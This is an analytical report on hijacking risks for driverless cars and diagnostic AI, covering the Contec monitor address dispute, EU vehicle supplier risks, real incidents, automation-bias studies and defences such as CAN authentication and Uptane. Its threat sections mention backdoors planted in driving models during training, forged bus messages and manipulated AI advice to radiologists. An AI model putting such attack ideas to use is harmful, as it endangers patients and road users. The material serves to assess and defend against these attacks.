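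Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* concludes instead that the connection is poor design. The security company bought one of the monitors and extracted its software. Contec's manuals print the address and tell hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer, so that the monitor connects to that computer. Contec's mistake was to choose an address that is valid on the public internet rather than one reserved for internal networks. If a hospital has not followed the manual, the monitor may therefore look for the computer on the internet.

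Claroty could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor while it was booting. It also found that no server at the address was offering files.

The official description has since moved closer to Claroty's account. In January, CISA wrote that the monitor "sends out remote access requests" (The Hacker News, *Critical Backdoor in Contec*, 2025), which suggests that it did so by itself. By March, the record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, described the function as starting when someone tries to update the monitor from its menu. It listed no known exploitation but still classed the function as hidden and noted that it could serve as a backdoor.

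Claroty's explanation fits the evidence better. A company that wanted a secret connection would have little reason to print the address in its manual, and someone in another country would have trouble using a bedside button to trigger it. None of the published findings show bad intentions at Contec, though this doesn't prove there were none.

The connection is dangerous either way. Claroty had already demonstrated an attack at a 2022 conference, using its own computer to impersonate the one at the fixed address and replace part of the monitor's software. The researchers could then make the monitor show false vital signs or disable it with ransomware. An attacker on a hospital's network could do the same without Contec's help.

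### What is known about vehicle suppliers

The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) examines similar worries about cars. The group, made up of the EU's member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, identified 107 risks, which national experts scored for impact and likelihood. The highest rating given was critical impact and medium likelihood, which 14 risks received. The group does not rank these 14 against one another.

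An attacker could manipulate a remote update to deliver malicious software. Open-source code that many carmakers use could contain a backdoor. A hostile country could also pressure a carmaker or major parts supplier to build in hidden functions, or tamper with driving software during training so that it misbehaves abroad at a chosen moment.

The scores are expert judgements about what could happen. The table separates what companies and researchers have done or found from what is still only suspected.

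| Concern | What is established | What remains a suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Remote shutdown | A tractor maker disabled machines stolen in Ukraine in 2022 | A government would order a carmaker to disable a fleet |
| Hidden access | The Norwegian transport company Ruter found an undisclosed function that let a manufacturer stop its buses | The manufacturer intended to misuse it |
| Malicious update | Kaspersky's researchers loaded altered software through a carmaker's servers | A carmaker would send such an update itself |
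| Tampered training | Researchers have put backdoors in experimental models | A driving system on sale contains one |

Suppliers from more than one country can shut down vehicles remotely. The NIS Cooperation Group notes that Stellantis, Volvo and Nissan, among others, offer anti-theft services that can immobilise a car or prevent it from restarting.

The group had no record of any attack on the AI inside a vehicle, but it added that such an attack would be hard to prove. The lack of recorded cases is therefore only modestly reassuring, though the difficulty of finding a backdoor isn't evidence that one exists.

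The assessment does not name the "hostile third country" it refers to. It considers manufacturers unlikely to abuse their access, since doing so would ruin their reputations and expose them to legal action, but it warns that a government could force a company to do so. US limits on Chinese vehicle technology stem from a similar concern. A supplier's home country affects how much pressure its government can apply, but does not show what the supplier's software contains. Inspectors can look for a hidden stop function in ordinary code, but a backdoor in a trained model may be spread over millions of weights, which would make it harder to find.

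According to the NIS Cooperation Group, existing EU approval rules cover tampering with updates by outsiders, if manufacturers apply the rules properly. They don't adequately cover a manufacturer that sends a malicious update, because manufacturers check the contents of their own updates. A digital signature doesn't help, since it would only confirm that the update came from the manufacturer. The group therefore recommends that the EU depend less on high-risk suppliers, especially for driving computers, communication systems and control units that accept remote updates.

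## Has it happened, and who would do it?

As of December 2026, no operator, police force or regulator appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious takeover of a moving driverless car, or the deliberate manipulation of a diagnostic AI in patient care. The closest real cases involve ordinary cars, taxis with human drivers and a blood-testing laboratory.

### How much the silence proves

A lack of reported attacks is reassuring only if an attack would probably have come to light. To use invented rates, suppose that nine in ten attacks become public. If three attacks had happened, the chance of all three staying secret would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if only one in ten becomes public, the chance of even ten attacks all staying secret would be about 35%.

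Driverless cars are probably closer to the first case. A robotaxi that drives somewhere it shouldn't has cameras and often witnesses. But someone still has to establish the cause, and in Wuhan the police blamed a malfunction without explaining it.

An attack on diagnostic AI may be hard to notice, because a false all-clear can pass for an ordinary error. Even when a hospital discovers a problem, the public may not hear of it. IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026) reports that trusts in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) have investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data since 2021 and referred 409 to the privacy regulator. Outsiders who counted only the referred cases would have missed about six in seven. Many of the unreferred breaches may have been too minor to refer, and all of them concerned privacy rather than false diagnoses.

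Attackers have also had few targets. Robotaxi fleets have only recently reached thousands of cars, and few clinics let diagnostic software report results on its own. The lack of recorded attacks so far is therefore weak evidence that they will stay rare once both are common.

### Cars that would not start in Austin

In early 2010, customers of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, complained that their cars would not start or that the horns would not stop honking. The dealership had fitted the cars with devices that let it block the ignition over the internet if a buyer fell behind on payments. Police said that a 20-year-old former employee had used a colleague's password to disable more than 100 cars (Carlton, 2010, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*). Some owners had to call tow trucks, and some missed work and lost pay.

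The dealership had closed the man's own account when it dismissed him. According to a report quoted in Schneier's *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*, the intruder allegedly started by looking up particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 whose cars had the device and worked through it alphabetically. He didn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the system accepted the password and carried out commands it was built to perform.

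The cars failed to start, so nobody lost control of one on the road. The dealership's staff first assumed mechanical faults, even though someone had been changing customers' names in the business records since mid-February, in one case to Tupac Shakur. Police eventually traced the activity to the former employee's computer.

### False taxi orders in Moscow

On 1 September 2022, someone used the app of Russia's largest taxi service, Yandex Taxi, to send dozens of taxis to the same part of Moscow. The hacker collective Anonymous claimed responsibility and said it had worked with the IT Army of Ukraine, a group of volunteer hackers. Security Affairs (2022) reports that the taxis blocked a main avenue for more than two hours. TaxiPoint reports that Yandex told Forbes drivers had lost about 40 minutes. Both may be true, since a street can stay jammed for longer than any one driver is stuck there.

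According to the National Law Review, Yandex did not confirm who was behind the orders, but said it had introduced new methods to detect such orders and would compensate the drivers. It is unclear whether the attackers broke into anything or simply placed many orders, as the pranksters in San Francisco later did with Waymo. Of the incidents here, this comes closest to hijacking, because the attackers chose where moving vehicles went. But each taxi had a driver, who could have turned around on seeing the queue.

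### Locked cars and stalled engines in Russia

In January 2026, a cyberattack hit Delta, a Russian company that sells alarm systems for homes, businesses and vehicles. Delta blamed an unnamed "hostile foreign state". The Record's *Russian security systems firm Delta hit by cyberattack, services disrupted* cites Russian media reports that customers could not switch off their car alarms or unlock their cars. The newspaper Kommersant also reported that engines shut down while cars were moving.

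That last report would make this the most serious case involving vehicles, but The Record could not verify it. If it is accurate, the attackers may have sent a command to stop the engines, or the alarm units may have shut the engines off after losing contact with Delta's servers. Only a command from the attackers would show that they controlled the cars.

A fault can have the same effect as an attack. From 28 November 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia would not start or suddenly lost power. ThaiCERT's *Porsche outage in Russia highlights security risks in connected vehicles* (2025) attributes this to a malfunction in their satellite security system, which could immobilise a car when it lost its connection. The country's largest Porsche dealer said someone might have done it deliberately, according to SQ Magazine (2025). Neither that suspicion nor the fact that the symptoms match a fault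 is enough to show whether it was an attack.

### The attack on London's blood tests

On 3 June 2024, the criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, which analyses blood samples for hospitals and family doctors in London. Qilin used ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money to restore them. By 22 September, the two worst-affected hospital groups had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to provisional figures in NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024).

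The Health Service Journal reported nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack, according to The Independent. Patient care suffered in about 170 of them, with severe harm in one, moderate harm in 14 and low harm in the rest. One patient at King's College Hospital died during the attack. The hospital's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result (The Record, *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS*, 2025). Claims Journal (2025) calls this the first known case of health officials publicly confirming that a cyberattack caused or contributed to a death.

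Nothing in these accounts suggests that Qilin altered a test result or touched a diagnostic AI. The attack was a denial of service and data theft, and the hospitals noticed it at once because the results stopped coming. Even so, Computer Weekly's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* reports that Synnovis needed nearly 18 months to finish its forensic investigation. An attacker who quietly changed a few results would leave investigators much less evidence.

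### Six kinds of attacker

The table compares the people who might try a hijacking. The last column gives the nearest real event for each. None of these events is a confirmed hijacking of a driverless car or a diagnostic AI.

| Attacker | Likely aim | Main advantage | Nearest real event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist | Ransom | Ready-made tools and experience | Synnovis, 2024 |
| Insider | Revenge, or a bribe | Passwords and knowledge of the system | Austin, 2010 |
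| Fraudster | A false payment or approval | Lawful control of the image or record | Ordinary billing fraud |
| Activist | Attention | Many helpers, little need for skill | Moscow, 2022 |
| State | Disruption or pressure on a rival | Money, time and power over suppliers | Delta, 2026, if the company is right |
| Terrorist | Deaths and fear | Willingness to kill strangers | Plots that came to nothing |

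The lack of known cases is more reassuring about some kinds of attacker than others. An extortionist has to tell the victim about the attack to get paid, although a victim who pays may keep it quiet. Activists and terrorists usually want publicity. A fraudster succeeds only if nobody notices, so the lack of known cases is least reassuring about fraud, such as a dermatologist altering a photograph to get a claim approved.

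States have the broadest capabilities. Zonouz (2026), in *America hacked Venezuela’s grid to literally turn off the lights*, attributes the blackout in the Venezuelan capital on 3 January 2026 to a US cyberattack. A state that can cause a blackout may have little need to hack robotaxis. The power cut in San Francisco stranded Waymo's cars without anyone attacking the company, and a blackout also harms many other targets. Hijacking would suit a state better if it wanted to harm one passenger or patient and make it look like an accident.

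### What the United Nations report says about terrorists

*Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), a report by the UN's counter-terrorism centre (UNCCT) and its crime research institute (UNICRI) that covers driverless cars, found no clear evidence that terrorist organisations had used AI directly, but it did find signs of interest. A 2016 video, apparently made by the Islamic State group, showed a remote-controlled car with mannequins inside to make it look occupied. In 2018, British prosecutors said that two supporters of the group had planned to use a driverless car in attacks, but the plan was never carried out.

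Driverless vehicles could appeal to attackers because they could use one as a weapon without dying or being caught in it. UNCCT and UNICRI also point out that a car designed to brake for pedestrians would frustrate such a plan. This protection works if the attacker can only tell the car where to go. It would fail against someone who could send commands directly to the steering and brakes, but that takes far more skill than the attacks with rented lorries and vans in the 2010s did. Terrorists have adopted drones, by contrast, because anyone can buy one cheaply.

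Later accounts make the UNCCT and UNICRI report sound more alarming than it is. Koithara, in *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'*, presents it as a new report from May 2025. Thorvaldsen, who runs a company that manages connected devices, writes in *Robotaxis are coming to London* (2026) that the UN labelled hijacked vehicles "slaughterbots", but the report uses that word for small armed drones with facial recognition. UNCCT and UNICRI state that their scenarios are not meant to indicate how likely they are.

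### Why ordinary crime may pay better

A criminal who wants money has easier options than hijacking vehicles or diagnostic AI, such as ransomware. Cluley (2026), in *Police arrest Qilin ransomware suspect on holiday*, reports that Qilin has hacked more than 4,000 organisations since 2022 and extorted over $140 million, or about $35,000 per victim. Cybernews' *Qilin hacker caught in Japan and handed over to Germany* cites a higher estimate from the security company Rapid7 of $193 million in nine months. The figures conflict, but either is a large income, and the method works on almost any company.

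Qilin's developers write the ransomware and let other criminals use it for a share of the ransom, so the same software can be used in thousands of attacks. Someone who wanted to hijack a robotaxi would have to study one company's cars and probably buy parts to test on, and could reuse little of that work elsewhere.

Attackers can also extort hospitals without tampering with diagnoses. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* (2026) describes a survey of 284 people who buy security products for European hospitals. Only 14% were confident that their hospital could work safely for 72 hours without its electronic records. Encrypting those records therefore puts a hospital under pressure within days, whereas a blackmailer who had altered a few scans would first have to convince the hospital that they had been altered. Extortion can still fail, as it did with Synnovis,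 which paid no ransom.

Criminals have also used robotaxis without hacking them. A burglar in San Francisco took a Waymo to a yoga studio, stole a large amount of clothing and left in the car within three minutes, according to Root.cz's *Robotaxi pomáhá zlodějům*. Waymo had deleted the car's interior video by the time the police obtained a warrant. Such deletion could also hamper an inquiry into a hijacking discovered months later.

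This sceptical argument is convincing for extortionists, but much less so for people who don't expect to profit. Neither the Austin intruder nor the Moscow activists had an obvious way to make money from the cars. ITPro reports that the medical technology company Stryker described a recent attack on itself as "destructive, not ransomware". Attacks could also become more profitable, because one that works on many brands is easier to sell or rent out. Chip.pl's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026) points out that competing carmakers use the same computer chips, so a flaw in one chip's software can expose hundreds of thousands of vehicles of different brands.

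### Does AI make an attack cheaper?

The sceptical argument is that these attacks cost too much to be worthwhile, but AI may lower that cost. Suppose a criminal would have to spend $500,000 preparing an attack on a robotaxi company, with a 10% chance of a $3 million ransom. The expected income is $300,000, so the attack loses $200,000 on average. If AI cut the preparation cost to $200,000, the same attack would gain $100,000 on average. But AI would also make ordinary ransomware attacks cheaper, so a criminal might still prefer those.

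The best example of AI reducing the work of hacking cars is from 2026, when Shah and Curry used it to help find a flaw in a carmaker's server. They were experienced researchers who knew where to look, so this doesn't show what a beginner could do with the same model. Many methods of breaking in don't require AI. Chip.pl notes that intruders still succeed with unchanged default administrator passwords.

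AI can help an attacker simply by working faster. UNCCT and UNICRI describe an early experiment in which an AI system and a person each sent deceptive messages on Twitter to get users to respond. The system succeeded with 275 of 819 users (34%) and the person with 49 of 129 (38%), but the system sent more than six times as many messages a minute. An attacker who can quickly try many weak points, such as the guessable passwords in the Kaspersky audit, is more likely to find one that works.

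Public institutes also evaluate how well AI models can hack. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, uses software tasks and simulated networks. A model that does well on a simulated company network might also be able to attack a carmaker's web servers or a hospital's office computers. But that result would be a poor measure of whether the model could get past a car's gateway or falsify a scan convincingly, because those steps depend on equipment that an ordinary company network doesn't contain.

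Even if an AI model found every flaw for them, attackers would still have to drive a van in front of the victim, plant a device beside the scanner or collect a ransom without being traced. Carmakers and hospitals can use the same models to find flaws before criminals do, but this only helps if they can fix the flaws soon, which is usually harder in cars than on a server.

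## What is lost when the human leaves?

A driver or clinician can protect a system against an attacker by noticing that something is abnormal, refusing to go along with a wrong act, slowing the spread of an error, and getting things working again afterwards. Hardly anyone hired drivers or radiologists for this protection, but it is lost when they leave unless the operator replaces it.

Most of the evidence on how well people catch automated systems' errors comes from experiments with faults and bad advice, not attacks. It still applies to attacks, because a driver who overlooks a steering fault would overlook the same movement if an attacker caused it. But an attacker can also choose when to act and hide the evidence, so people may do worse than they did in these experiments.

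### What drivers notice

Many cars on sale steer and control their own speed but require the driver to keep watching the road. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from such systems on ordinary trips. They looked closely at 6,206 cases in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. When drivers took over by braking or steering, 65.6% had started to do so before the system switched off. Takeovers were also more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking predicted. Drivers evidently notice when the software isn't braking as they would, and they act without waiting for an alarm. Because the recordings are of takeovers, they can't show how often a driver should have stepped in but didn't.

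Attentive people also do well when a car drifts without warning. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a driving simulator, with a steering error of varying size in every 15-second trial. Drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials. However, they knew to watch for errors and met one every few seconds. From the spread of reaction times, the researchers estimated that with the car two seconds from leaving the road, about 1.3% of drivers would react too late, or 4.4% if they were also doing a listening task.

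People supervise automation much less well after it has worked reliably for a while. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes test-track experiments in which drivers supervised a very reliable system for half an hour. The vehicle in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits and reminded drivers to watch the road. These drivers saw the object but expected the car to avoid it.

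Passengers who trust a driverless car might not react if a hijacker made it swerve. In *Do you trust me?*, people rode on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself, while an experimenter secretly steered from the back seat. After a couple of hours, most did nothing when the car suddenly swerved to avoid a hazard.

A false route is even harder to notice because the car moves normally. In one simulator experiment, 40 people made deliveries in an unfamiliar city using a navigation app that received false positions. Over four drives, 38 followed it to the wrong place every time. The other two noticed that the type of road or a filling station outside didn't match the map.

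### Can a driver take back control in time?

A driver who notices a problem can intervene only if there is time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how long drivers take to make their first deliberate steering or braking movement after the car asks them to take over. One analysis of 520 test conditions and cases in the literature gives an average of 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 75 metres. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and within studies a minority of drivers needed far longer than the rest.

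According to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, drivers take over faster when the situation is urgent, when they aren't holding a phone, and when the car alerts them with a sound or vibration. A hijacked car would probably give no alert. Even a car that hasn't been hijacked may alert the driver too late. In road tests of two cars reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, the warning came only about half a second before the car left its lane.

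The danger often peaks after the driver has taken control. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead. They calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two would take to collide at their current speeds. In 78.5% of cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average low point came about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

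This means that a person can't undo a sudden attack in dense traffic. It doesn't mean that taking over made things worse, because drivers take over when a danger is growing, and braking takes a moment to have an effect. A driver is much more useful against a slow attack, such as a diversion to the wrong address, provided they notice it.

### How often do radiologists follow wrong advice?

A radiologist has minutes rather than seconds to reject a diagnostic AI's suggestion, so time is less of an obstacle. The bigger obstacle is automation bias, people's tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

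In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

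| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures count wrong categories, not only missed cancers, and some of the errors would change little for the patient. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, also cautions against applying them directly to practice, because no real AI product was involved. The advice was also wrong unusually often, in almost a third of cases, which might make the result too pessimistic or too optimistic. Readers who see wrong suggestions that often have more chance to become suspicious than readers who see one a year.

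An experiment in Milan came closer to a hijacking, because the researchers secretly altered the output of a working model. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus a heatmap marking the parts of the image that had influenced the model. They shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the radiologists saw the altered advice before forming an opinion, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it afterwards, they still abandoned a correct answer in 61 of 180 (33.9%), so reading the image first gave almost no protection.

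Heatmaps roughly halved both rates, though the drop may be partly due to practice, since the heatmap sessions came last. The researchers altered the recommendations, and if the heatmaps still came from the unaltered model, readers could see when a heatmap contradicted a recommendation. An attacker who controlled the whole display could falsify the heatmap too.

### False alarms and false reassurance

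Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied how a commercial AI product's real mistakes affected people reading mammograms. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and their eyes settled on fewer points per second.

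False alarms had no such effect. On 14 cases without cancer where the AI had marked something suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. A mark directs readers to one place, which they can inspect and dismiss. Without a mark, they have to search the whole image and may not look as hard. Suppressing the AI's marks would therefore be a good way for an attacker to hide a cancer. However, the AI had missed the cancers in this test without being attacked, so they were probably hard to spot. More readers would notice an obvious tumour even if an attacker suppressed its mark.

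Experience seems to help more against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with a false AI finding as unremarkable when reading without the AI, but only 23.3% when reading with it. The very experienced readers' rate stayed at 63.3%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar gap among trainees. Misleading output almost halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while accuracy stayed about the same for residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation. Training on the task may therefore help, but briefing people about AI may not. A small pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, found no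 significant difference between groups of radiologists who had been encouraged beforehand to take different attitudes towards the AI.

Reviewers can also err by ignoring correct advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. It may have affected ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening trial of about 55,000 women that used an AI system as a third reader. According to DOTmed, radiologists recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist, although the AI's flags more often turned out to be cancer. Reviewers might also distrust an alarm that warned of tampering.

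### Slowing an error and recovering from it

A driver controls one car, and a radiologist reads one patient's scan at a time. If an attacker falsifies the advice that a central server sends to 50 hospitals, a different person still reviews each false result, and some of these people will reject the advice. Even the inexperienced readers in the Dratsch experiment chose the right category about one time in five when the advice was wrong. If five such readers each judged one manipulated case independently, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would get it right.

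A doctor who disagrees with the AI usually corrects the report and moves on. That protects one patient, but it stops the attack only if someone collects these disagreements and notices that they have become more common. Drivers share information more easily because other people can see a traffic jam. The taxi drivers in Moscow could turn around without asking anyone, but robotaxis might have to wait for their operator.

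Human review takes time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers in Taib's study needed a median of 25 seconds for a mammogram with no AI marks and 34 seconds for one with four or more. An attacker could add false marks to slow readers until they fell behind.

Recovery depends on people who can still do the work without the software. In Austin, a police officer could move a Waymo that was blocking an ambulance because the car had a steering wheel. A hospital has to reread every scan that compromised software cleared. If the software had cleared 100 X-rays a day by itself for 90 days, rereading all 9,000 at one minute each would take a radiologist 150 hours, on top of the work of reading new patients' scans. A hospital that had given up most of its radiologists would struggle to find those hours. Rereading also works only if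 the archive still holds the original images.

### Evidence the attacker has not altered

A reviewer can help only by seeing something that the attacker has not changed. If someone falsifies a result on its way back from the model, a radiologist who opens the original scan can find the error. But if someone has already added a convincing false tumour to the scan, the radiologist sees it too, and in experiments such scans deceived most radiologists. A tissue sample or an earlier scan from another hospital could have exposed the false tumour, but more careful reading would not have.

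A family doctor who receives only "no disease" from an eye-screening device, with no evidence to check it against, has no particular reason to doubt the result.

Someone in a car can look out of the window, and an intruder on the company's servers cannot falsify that view. It shows an obstacle at once but is less help against a wrong route. A remote worker sees only what the car's cameras send, so false images could mislead both the car and the person advising it.

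### How many cases pass before someone catches one?

Suppose an attacker manipulates one case after another. A clinic audits a randomly chosen share q of all its cases, and an auditor who looks at a manipulated case catches it with probability d. The audit then catches each manipulated case with probability q × d. Write m for the mean number of manipulated cases up to and including the first one caught. There is always at least one case, and if the audit misses it, which happens with probability 1 − qd, the clinic is back where it started. This gives:

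m = 1 + (1 − qd) × m, so m = 1/(qd)

When d is 0.5, the mean is 2 cases if someone reviews every case and 200 if someone audits 1%. The table adds two lower values of d. The first, 0.39, is the share of AI-missed cancers that Taib's readers still found. The second, 0.2, is roughly how often Dratsch's inexperienced readers were right despite wrong advice. Neither study measured whether readers could detect tampering, so both values are only rough guides.

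| Share of cases audited | d = 0.5 | d = 0.39 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 20 | 26 | 50 |
| 1% | 200 | 256 | 500 |

Auditing one case in a hundred instead of every case does far more harm here than replacing a good auditor with a poor one. An attack can also go uncaught for much longer than the average. With a 1% audit and d at 0.5, there is about a 5% chance that 600 manipulated cases pass without a catch. Even an auditor who finds a wrong diagnosis may mistake it for an ordinary error, and the attack then continues.

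The formula assumes that the audits are independent, so that missing one case makes the auditor no more likely to miss the next. An attacker who uses the same trick every time breaks this assumption. If auditors always detect one trick and never detect another, and the attacker is equally likely to choose either, the average chance of catching a case is still 0.5. With independent audits, the chance that ten manipulated cases in a row would survive a review of every case would be about one in a thousand. When all ten use the same trick, it is one in two, because auditors never catch the undetectable trick, however many cases the clinic reviews.

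A less extreme version has the same problem. If auditors catch one trick 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the average detection rate is again 50%, but even when they review every case, the mean number of cases until they catch the trick rises from 2 to about 5.6. A second auditor who looks at the same falsified scans adds little, but one who works from different evidence, such as a biopsy, can restore some independence.

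### Seconds on the road and months in the clinic

A hijacked car can hurt someone before a person can react, but the harm is visible. A crash leaves witnesses and damage and usually leads to an investigation, and the operator can take the other cars off the road the same day. Checking a sample of trips the following week is too late to prevent the first crash, but it may reveal a slower attack, such as a series of small detours.

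In a clinic, by contrast, a second doctor often has hours or days to look at the scan, but nothing prompts anyone to do so, and the patient with the false all-clear goes home. Taib and colleagues relied on tissue tests or three years of follow-up to establish which mammograms the AI had read correctly. A clinic that waits for the same kind of evidence may give an attacker a long time to act before anyone notices. If someone falsified ten results a month and the first missed disease caused symptoms after six months, about 60 patients would already have a false result. Even then, the doctors treating that first patient would discover the attack only if they suspected something other than an ordinary missed case.

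Human review before the system acts is therefore better suited to diagnosis than to driving, where a person is too slow to stop many attacks. Oddly, the economic case for removing people is similar in both. A clinic saves money by skipping the review of scans that look healthy, but a hidden cancer would be in one of those scans.

### The case for taking people out

People also create openings for attackers. The Austin intruder was a former employee with a colleague's password. Hospital staff open fraudulent emails, and a driver may accept a stranger's Bluetooth request. When an operator removes a person, attackers have one fewer person to bribe, threaten or deceive, and one fewer account to steal.

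A human driver can make a harmless attack dangerous. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) put drivers in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway while they did a word puzzle. As the car began to overtake, a ransom message for £200 in Bitcoin appeared on its screen. The car kept driving normally, but nine of the 33 drivers whose data the software recorded took control, and one of them crashed about four seconds after the message appeared. In a separate run, the turn signals failed without notice and six of 32 drivers took over. Nobody took over in the run without a failure. An attacker who controlled only the screen could therefore have caused a crash by frightening the driver. One crash in a simulator is weak evidence, but a passenger in a car without pedals could not have taken control and crashed in this way.

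Manual controls also give hijackers a way in. A passenger can grab a steering wheel, and an intruder in a clinic can use an override meant for doctors. Removing these controls prevents this misuse, but people can no longer use them properly either.

Removing a person doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) used the records of 50,000 women from two British screening centres, where two people normally read each mammogram. Replacing the second reader with AI gave results that were no worse, within a margin of 5%, after human arbitrators had settled disagreements. This is good evidence about ordinary errors, but it doesn't cover an attacker who controls the AI. A human also remained the first reader.

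These arguments are strongest where a person has access to the system but contributes little, like a driver who no longer watches the road or a doctor who signs whatever the software writes. None of the experiments compared the security of a system with and without its staff, so nobody can yet quantify the tradeoff.

After the driver or radiologist is gone, engineers still write the updates, administrators hold the passwords, and remote workers advise the cars. There are fewer of these people than there were drivers or radiologists, but each can affect more cars or patients. A dishonest radiologist can falsify only their own patients' reports, while a dishonest administrator of a shared server may be able to falsify those of every clinic that uses it.

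## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The best-supported defences limit what an attacker can do after breaking in. A gateway can stop a car's infotainment unit from sending commands to the brakes, and ordinary program code can stop a language model from changing a dose. Defences that try to recognise an attack in progress are less certain, and each false alarm can leave a car stopped in traffic or a patient waiting.

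### Barriers inside the car

A gateway between a car's networks stops an attack like the one on the Jeep, unless the intruder can also take over the gateway. The gateway still has to pass some messages, which an intruder can misuse. Strict rules on which messages may pass also reduce the carmaker's flexibility, because engineers have to revise them whenever a new feature needs data from another network.

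Carmakers can also authenticate messages on the CAN bus. The sending unit uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message and a counter, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check the code. An attacker without the key can't compute a valid code for a forged message, and replaying a recorded message fails because its counter is out of date.

Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 150 papers on CAN attacks and defences in *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road*. They cite a suggestion from AUTOSAR, a car-software standards group, to use 24 bits for the authentication code. That leaves 40 of a standard message's 64 bits for data, and a unit with more to send has to split it across messages, which adds traffic. A random guess at the code has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being right. At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker would need nearly five hours on average for one success,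 and the failed guesses would be easy to notice.

Authentication is weaker against an attacker who controls a unit with a valid key. Units that receive the same broadcast often share one key, so any of them can pose as another. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) describes the same gap in two newer protection schemes for car networks. Extra checks on the sender can close this gap, but they may discard some genuine messages. Alternatively, a central monitor can share a different key with each unit and destroy forged messages before the other units accept them.

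*CAN Disabler* (2026) builds the defence into the hardware that connects each unit to the bus. This hardware stores a list of which messages the unit may send and how often, for example once every two milliseconds. It enforces these limits even if an attacker has replaced the unit's software, so a hijacked infotainment unit could not send brake commands or flood the bus. The added processing time was small compared with the interval between messages, but carmakers would have to fit new hardware.

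None of this stops a hijacked brake unit from sending false data under its own name. To detect that, another computer has to compare the data with how the car is actually moving.

Researchers have studied attacks that block the bus much less than forged messages. Only five of the 107 defence papers in Serag and colleagues' review mainly address keeping the bus available. One proposed defence forces an attacking unit off the bus, which works well if the unit runs the radio. If the unit controls the brakes and only some of its messages are malicious, cutting it off could be more dangerous than the attack.

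### Updates that cannot go backwards

A digital signature on an update does not stop an attacker from installing an old, genuine version with a known flaw, because the old signature is still valid. Rollback protection prevents this by numbering each version. The car stores the highest number it has installed and rejects anything lower.

Uptane, a widely used framework for car updates, also splits the maker's authority between two servers. One holds the signed software, and the other assigns versions to cars. The car's main computer installs an update only if the signed information from both servers matches. An intruder on the second server could send cars genuine software that was wrong for them, but could not get them to install new software as long as the first server's signing keys were stored elsewhere. This split would have made Kaspersky's attack through the carmaker's servers harder.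 It does not protect against a maker that signs malicious software itself.

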